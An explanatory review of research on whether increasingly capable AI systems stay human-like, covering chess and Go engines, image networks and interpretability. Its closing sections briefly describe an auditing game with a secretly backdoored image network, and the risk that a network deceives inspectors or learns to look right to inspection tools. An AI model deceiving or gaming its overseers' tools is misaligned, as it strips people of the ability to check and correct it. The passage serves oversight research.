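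In *AHD Agent*, Lv, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the model even more control. At each step, the model chooses whether to test a heuristic, request statistics about the practice problems, check how much its new code differs from earlier attempts, or stop. They train a small open model to make these choices, using reinforcement learning on four kinds of routing task. The reward is the final heuristic's improvement over a starting heuristic, with fixed penalties for code that is missing or doesn't work.

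On one truck-routing task with 100 customers, the trained model's heuristics gave routes 21.2% longer than the reference solutions after about 15 tests. Three systems with fixed procedures and larger models used 100 tests each, and their routes were 26.6% to 31.9% longer. Most of the trained model's advantage came from its training. Averaged over several problem sizes, the same small model's routes were 37.6% longer than the reference solutions without the training and 21.2% longer with it. GPT-4o, a larger model without the special training, often did worse when it was free to choose its own procedure than when it followed a fixed one, partly because it stopped after 5 to 12 tests.

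The trained model also did well on some tasks it was not trained on, including choosing items for several knapsacks. It was weaker on bin packing, where DeepACO, a specialised neural method, did better. On the truck-routing task, a neural network that builds routes directly came within 3.8% of the reference solutions. People who want readable code may have to accept worse results, at least with rules this simple.

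### Had the model read the answer?

FunSearch's packing rules resemble best fit partly because FunSearch started from best fit. Even a search that starts from an empty function uses a model trained on human programs, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that such models tend to write code with human traits. When an evolved rule agrees with an expert's, human influence is therefore a more likely explanation than it was for AlphaZero.

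Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a result better than any published one can't have come from the training text. This is convincing for cap sets, which mathematicians have studied for decades. It is less convincing for bin packing, where the distributions were new and the successful idea, to avoid leaving gaps too small to use, is fairly natural. The model may have combined ideas from its training text. The same doubt applies to classical planning, because researchers have written about its standard test problems for years.

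The contests are better evidence because nobody had published solutions to those problems. Researchers can also test for this by changing a familiar problem, as they did with learning-rate schedules. If the smallest item were 5 units instead of 20, a gap of 15 units could still be filled, so a rule based on the problem itself should stop avoiding such gaps. If the search kept producing thresholds near 20, the model would probably be repeating something it had read.

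## What happens to resemblance when systems become stronger than people

A program that plays better than people must sometimes choose differently from them. As it improves, the differences might stay small, or they might grow until people can no longer follow what it does. Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, had a conjecture about this. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) after many exchanges with Olah, who called the post a "pretty accurate description" in a comment.

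Very simple models are easy to understand. Shannon's chess formula, for example, plainly counts a queen as nine pawns. Neural networks are harder to understand, and Olah thinks weak ones are especially hard because they are too small to express more than confused versions of the concepts they need. A weak image-recognition network might have one unit that responds to both dogs' ears and folded curtains, while a better network has a separate unit for each. Olah based this on his observation that stronger networks seemed to have clearer concepts. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to understand than AlexNet, a less advanced image-recognition network. He expected concepts to keep getting clearer up to about human level. Beyond that, he expected networks to move to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

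People may still be able to learn alien concepts. When a commenter asked about AlphaGo Zero, Olah said he could only speculate, but hoped that people could understand its concepts with effort. He expected stronger systems to have concepts that take more and more work to master but are extremely useful to anyone who does.

Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, doubted the evidence. It is hard to be confident that a unit detects dogs' ears, for example, without knowing how the network computes the unit's activation. If researchers search widely enough for the image that activates a unit most, they get bizarre pictures that don't look like anything. Filan also pointed out that a clear concept can be hard to find. People understand each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring.

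### What a test would need

A good test would take many networks with the same design and goal, from weak ones to ones far stronger than any person, and measure them all in the same way. If Olah is right, resemblance to people should rise until the networks reach about human level and then fall. Evidence against the conjecture would be that resemblance never rose, peaked far below human level, or stayed high long after the networks had overtaken people. Whether a strong network's concepts are "crisp" needs a separate test. If people couldn't learn them even with plenty of time and help, the concepts might be muddled rather than clear but unfamiliar.

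Agreement between moves is a risky measure for this purpose. Suppose every position has one good move and one bad one, and people find the good move 70% of the time. If a program finds it with probability *q*, and its mistakes have nothing to do with people's, the two agree at a rate of

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*.

Suppose people pick the better of two moves 70% of the time, and a program's mistakes are independent of theirs. The program would agree with people 50% of the time if it guessed, 58% if it were as good as they are, and 70% if it were always right. Agreement can therefore keep rising far beyond human level because people are usually right. It falls only if the program used to share people's mistakes and stops making them. For example, an exact copy of one player would agree with that player every time, but if it then learned to play perfectly, agreement would drop to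 70%.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), a large comparison of image networks using human participants, found evidence against the first half of the conjecture. Single units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more data, and neither the design nor the training method helped. This is fairly strong evidence about single units, but a network may store a clear concept across several units, which these experiments would not have detected.

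### How well chess engines predict human moves

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) used versions of the same chess program at different strengths to predict what people would play. They took games from Lichess, sorted the players into nine groups with ratings from 1100 to 1900, and collected about 500,000 positions per group. They left out the first ten moves of each game, five by each side, because many players memorise openings. They also left out moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

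"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior: Chess as a Model System" tested Stockfish at search depths from 1 to 15, when it still used its hand-written evaluation. The paper also tested eight versions of Leela, the open program modelled on AlphaZero, taken from different points in its training. For comparison, it introduced Maia, a network like Leela's that learns from human games and predicts the next move without search. Each of the nine copies of Maia trained on 12 million games between players of similar rating.

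The table gives the share of human moves that five versions of each program matched, in the rating group where that version did best.

| Program | Weakest version | Second | Third | Fourth | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela (internal ratings 1000 to 3200) | 26.3% | 31.4% | 37.1% | 40.2% | 46.0% |
| Stockfish (depth 1 to 15) | 39.1% | 35.4% | 39.8% | 40.6% | 41.1% |
| Maia (trained on players rated 1100 to 1900) | 50.8% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 52.9% |

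Leela matched human moves more often as it got stronger, with no sign of a decline. Its ratings come from its own scale, so they don't show exactly where it overtook people, but the later versions were extremely strong. Stockfish's match rate dipped at depth 5, then rose slightly and levelled off. Even for players rated 1100, the best predictor among the Stockfish versions was usually one of the strongest, although it plays far better chess than they do. We would expect this from the formula above for programs that never learned people's mistakes. In Go, the stronger of AlphaGo Zero's two versions also predicted slightly more professional moves than the weaker one.

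Maia behaves differently because it learned people's mistakes too. Each copy best predicts the moves of players rated close to those it learned from, and does worse with stronger or weaker players. Adding a little search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, presumably because people don't look ahead in the same way. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate copies with one network that takes the players' ratings into account, and it matched or beat the earlier models at every level.

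McIlroy-Young and colleagues also counted how often the programs chose the same move. The strongest Leela matched the 1900 Maia in 63% of positions but matched the deepest Stockfish in only 47%. So a very strong self-taught network can play more like a model of ordinary club players than like another strong engine.

These results count against a simple version of the conjecture, in which playing much better than people means choosing the same moves as people less often. But the main tests used players rated up to 1900, far below the world's best, and included easy positions, where all the programs matched people more often. The strongest programs might be increasingly disagreeing with top players on contested moves while still agreeing with club players on obvious ones. Olah's conjecture is also about concepts, and two players can make the same move for different reasons.

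### Image networks that look in the wrong places

The best evidence that resemblance to people rises and then falls comes from image recognition. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with people on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to find out which parts of a picture each relied on.

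The human data came mainly from an online game called ClickMe. A player marks the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object, and a neural network partner tries to name the object from those parts alone. Averaging over players gives a map of the important areas for each of nearly 200,000 photographs. Fel and colleagues made comparable maps for the networks by calculating how much a small change to each pixel would affect the network's answer. They then measured the correlation between how the human and network maps ranked the pixels, and divided it by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two random halves of the human players. A network that matched people as well as people match each other would score 100%.

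DenseNet121 matched people's maps best, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match got worse as accuracy rose. ConvNext was the most accurate, naming 85.8% of objects correctly, but its match was only 22%, no better than that of BagNet33, which named 63% correctly. People mostly picked out parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while the networks relied more on the surroundings. Half of the 84 networks matched people's maps less well than a single average map that mostly highlighted the middle of the picture.

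Fel and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared the decisions of people and networks. They showed 199 people pictures in which only some of the important pixels were visible and gave them 550 milliseconds to say whether there was an animal. The networks did the same task. BagNet33 improved most like people as more of the picture appeared, although it was one of the least accurate networks.

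Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to the brain. They fitted weighted sums of a network's activations to recordings from neurons in the part of a monkey's brain that helps it recognise objects, to predict how strongly each neuron would respond to a picture. Over the years, networks predicted these responses better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, at which point they explained about half of the variation. Predictions then got worse as accuracy rose further.

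The trend also reversed in a second set of recordings. The study included hundreds of networks, of which 111 were about as accurate as people and four were better. EVA-02, one of those four, was released in 2023 but predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019. Since only four networks had surpassed people, most of the decline happened at or below human accuracy. This roughly fits the conjecture, though the peak seems to come somewhat early.

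It is less clear that these networks found better concepts. Fel and colleagues warn that many ImageNet labels are wrong and that some of the recent gains may come from shortcuts in the dataset. If photographs of one kind of fish often include the angler's hands, a network can raise its score by looking for hands, even though that is a worse way to recognise fish. Linsley and colleagues found similar reversals on harder versions of ImageNet, so this explanation is somewhat less likely to account for everything. However, the two studies are not independent, because Linsley and Serre worked on both and both use ClickMe.

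Other measures have moved in the opposite direction, so a network's mistakes can become more like people's even as the parts of an image it relies on become less like those people use. Linsley and colleagues mention earlier work in which more accurate networks made more human-like errors, and Fel and colleagues cite evidence that networks had become more human-like at recognising objects through visual noise.

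### Making a network look where people look

If accuracy forced networks away from human strategies, training them to be more human should make them less accurate. Fel and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the usual training goal, so that the network minimised

classification error + *λ* × difference between its map and people's map,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The number *λ* sets how much the maps matter. A vision transformer trained this way went from a 28.7% match with people to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by about 4%. Two other networks improved in both respects too, while a fourth became much more human-like and only slightly more accurate.

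Networks trained on people's maps matched those maps better, as expected, but they also became more human-like in the timed animal test, which was not part of their training. Linsley and colleagues report that the method also improved predictions of the monkeys' neural activity. So a more accurate network doesn't have to be less human-like, at least at this scale. The drift may occur simply because nothing in the training discourages it. The human maps may also have improved accuracy by steering networks away from shortcuts, in which case the benefit could disappear on tasks where people look in the wrong places.

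### A fall across layers is not a fall with strength

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov and colleagues make the stronger claim that their chess network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. The network is an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They fitted probes to layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 to detect six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where enemy pawns can't drive a knight away. The probes were right up to 85% of the time in the early layers but only 50% to 65% by layer 15.

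This comparison is within one network, whose layers are successive steps in choosing a single move, so later layers do not represent stronger players. Probes for material and threats also became less accurate in AlphaZero's later layers, perhaps because the network no longer needed those quantities. To learn what happens as strength increases, Lomasov and colleagues would have to run the same probes on weaker and stronger networks, or on checkpoints of this one.

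The concept may also still be there in another form. Suppose an early layer records whether White's king is the safer one. To choose a move, it is more useful to know whether the player *to move* has the safer king, so a later layer might store that instead, along with whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Does the player to move have the safer king? | Is White's king safer? |
|---|---|---|
| White | Yes | Yes |
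| White | No | No |
| Black | Yes | No |
| Black | No | Yes |

The first two columns determine the third exactly, so the network has lost no information. But a weighted sum of those two columns, with a cut-off between yes and no, can get at most three of the four rows right. A linear probe would therefore make the concept appear to have faded when the network had only re-encoded it.

Lomasov and colleagues also used a small neural network as a probe, which could in principle recover a concept in this form. Its accuracy fell in the later layers too. But it did worse than the simpler probes throughout, scoring only 57% to 67% on ordinary chess positions, so it had probably not learned well from the roughly 1,500 positions available. Its lower accuracy in the later layers is therefore weak evidence that the concepts were gone.

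They also trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, where the pieces start on shuffled squares. They say accuracy dropped by 10% to 20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. In their results, though, the best type of probe lost 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. Some loss is natural on unfamiliar positions, so this is modest evidence of memorising.

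The AlphaZero study by McGrath and colleagues comes closer to testing the conjecture because it compared checkpoints. Using probes, they could still detect many human concepts in the fully trained network, which was far stronger than any person, so AlphaZero apparently kept much of what people know. The probes would have missed anything alien that it had also learned, because they tested only for concepts on the researchers' list.

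### Searching AlphaZero for new concepts

Olah had also suggested using networks as a kind of microscope. People would train a network to predict something, look inside to see what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. Filan noted in the review of the 2019 post that Go would be a natural place to try this. Players had already learned a great deal from watching strong programs, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside them.

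In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. To find positions where advanced knowledge matters, they compared two late versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart and kept the positions where the two chose different moves.

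In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it likes best and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept explains the preference, and that a weighted sum of the network's activations can measure how strongly the concept is present. They looked for the weights **v** that

minimise Σ |*v*ᵢ|, such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

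where **z**ₜ⁺ are the activations at step *t* of the preferred line and **z**ₜ⁻ those at the same step of a rejected one. The condition means that the concept is at least as strong in the preferred line throughout. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. As in the sparse probes, keeping the weights small drives most of them to zero. (Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the condition as printed, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides.)

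Suppose there are two activations and the minimum gap is 1. At the first step, the preferred line is higher by 2 on the first activation and by 1 on the second. At the next step, it is higher by 2 on the first and lower by 1 on the second. The smallest weights that give a gap of at least 1 at both steps are 0.5 and 0. The second activation gets no weight because it doesn't consistently favour the preferred line. This type of problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

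Two lines of play can differ in many accidental ways, so the team also compared the preferred line with rejected ones that branched off later. The earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, also tested the method on known strategic themes. When the team shifted AlphaZero's activations in the direction of a theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme. This suggests that AlphaZero uses at least some of the directions the method finds.

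### Keeping only new and teachable concepts

Many of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so the team applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another network could learn. The student was an early checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The team trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the gain did not come simply from having a strong teacher. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

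The second filter was for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. They then tested how well they could rebuild each concept from the main patterns of activation in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always did better. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

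In the layer that Schut and colleagues found most promising, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns and the human games 7,857, about 5% fewer. The team takes this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, though a pattern may be missing from human games only because people rarely reach the positions that produce it. The filter is better at finding unusual concepts than new ones, and the team accepts that a concept that passes it may be closely related to familiar ones.

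### Four grandmasters take the test

The students were four of the world's best players, named in the earlier version as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

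| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If the scores changed by whole numbers in that pattern, the ordinary standard error across the concepts would be at least 0.32. The gain would still be more than two standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

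The cause of the gain is much harder to establish because there was no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the team assigned puzzles at random. The players may also have learned only that AlphaZero tends to choose surprising moves, and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think players at this level look for such moves anyway. As a control, a second group could have studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The team ran this control with the student networks, but recruiting another four players of this strength would be difficult.

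One of the puzzles shows what an unfamiliar concept can look like. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, so that Black would push a pawn to attack it, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened the shelter around Black's king. Because of this, White could give up a queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmaster, who solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

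Another player seems not to have learned the concept, which involved gaining space instead of winning back a lost pawn. The player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected it in a similar position afterwards, expecting that Black could keep the extra material. The team also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

Some of these choices may be sensible for people. AlphaZero learned by playing an opponent as strong as itself, and its training gave it no reason to win quickly. A person gets tired, plays on a clock, and faces opponents who make mistakes, so a simpler plan may work better. Since the test measured only agreement with AlphaZero, it can't show whether the grandmasters became better players.

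### Go players before and after superhuman programs

Go provides evidence from many more people. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how computers have changed expert play, describes a study by Choi and colleagues of the quality of Go players' individual moves. Move quality was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. It then improved by more than half a percentage point within a year and by about two points in under two years, before levelling off. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

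Many other things could have changed in 2017, so a comparison group is valuable. According to the same review, Shin and colleagues found one in the Korean army, where Go players had no access to the new programs. These players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement than a before-and-after comparison, but it isn't conclusive, because soldiers may also have less time to study Go.

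In another 2023 study, Shin and colleagues examined whether players were doing anything new. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports much more innovation in openings between 2018 and 2021, along with better moves. Newer moves tended to go with better decisions. The programs may have freed players to explore ideas that tradition had discouraged, or players may have been copying the programs' moves, which were good and new to human play. If a strong program graded the moves, copying would raise the grades even among players who didn't understand the moves.

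In either case, the programs changed how people play. Their moves once looked very strange. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which the program calculated a person would choose only once in 10,000 times. Professionals' moves have since become more like the programs', so researchers who test Olah's conjecture should use a fixed set of human games, preferably from before people could learn from such programs.

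### Judging an unfamiliar choice

While people are still learning, they may have to decide whether to accept a strong system's choice. This is difficult even for experts in games they know well. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that Deep Blue's play in the second game of the 1997 match surprised Kasparov so much that he accused IBM of cheating, and he maintained the accusation for nearly 20 years. The opposite danger is trusting a bad move, as when KataGo played confidently into ring attacks that a novice could have seen. An expert can't tell just by looking at a strange move whether it is good, like Deep Blue's, or a mistake, like KataGo's.

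Rejecting every choice that looks wrong can discard many good ones. Suppose a system makes 100 choices that experts find unfamiliar, of which 90 are improvements and 10 are blunders. If a reviewer rejects 60 of the improvements and eight of the blunders, the share of blunders among the accepted choices falls from 10% to about 6%, but two-thirds of the improvements are lost. Accepting all 100 choices keeps every improvement but also all ten blunders, which may be unacceptable if one of them could kill a patient.

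The most reliable way to check a system's choice is to try it and measure the result, as playouts do in backgammon, but this works only where researchers can easily repeat the situation. Even then, playouts between copies of KataGo would probably miss its weakness to ring attacks.

A second program can help check a move, but disagreement alone is too common to be a useful warning of a mistake. In the Maia study, the strongest versions of Leela and Stockfish chose the same move less than half the time. Agreement is more reassuring, though programs with similar training may share a weakness. Comparing how much worse each program rates the other's move than its own is more useful.

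Looking inside the system can sometimes reveal why it made a choice. Olah hoped that researchers would audit networks before using them, and Hubinger describes a game his team used to practice auditing. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to find the change without seeing the network's errors. The game is useful mainly because it tests whether the auditing tools work. Hubinger adds that auditing would be much less dependable if a network were trying to deceive the people inspecting it.

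Each method of inspecting a system's internals also has its own limits. Probes can detect only the concepts that researchers list in advance. Schut and colleagues note that maps of important inputs can be plainly wrong, and that their own method misses any concept that a weighted sum can't capture. Even when researchers find a real concept, they learn why the system made a choice but not whether the choice was good. KataGo, for example, misjudges rings of stones, and a perfect explanation of its judgement wouldn't make that judgement correct.

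Developers could instead train systems to work in more human ways, as Fel and colleagues did with image networks. Reviewers would then meet fewer surprises, but the systems may lose real improvements where the human way is worse. Olah and his colleagues pointed out a subtler risk, that a network rewarded for looking right in the tools researchers use to inspect it may learn to do so without working as it appears to.

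Predicting human errors could also help the reviewer. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a network to predict when a chess player is about to blunder, defined as making a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. A similar tool could warn reviewers when they face a situation where human judgement often fails, so that they seek another opinion before overruling the system. Training it would require a trustworthy way to label past decisions as blunders. Stockfish can do this for club players' chess moves, but nothing comparable exists for most medical decisions.

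Hubinger goes further and suggests that concepts become hard to understand beyond human level only because the overseer is an unaided person. With enough help from AI assistants, the overseer might keep up. The assistants would then have to judge unfamiliar choices correctly, and the overseer would have to know when to trust them. Researchers could test this by mixing known blunders with sound but unfamiliar choices and seeing which ones the overseer and assistants reject. If they reject 80% of the blunders but also 75% of the sound choices, they are hardly better than chance. Even a good score would be only partly reassuring, because a blunder that researchers know how to plant may be easier to spot than one nobody has thought of.
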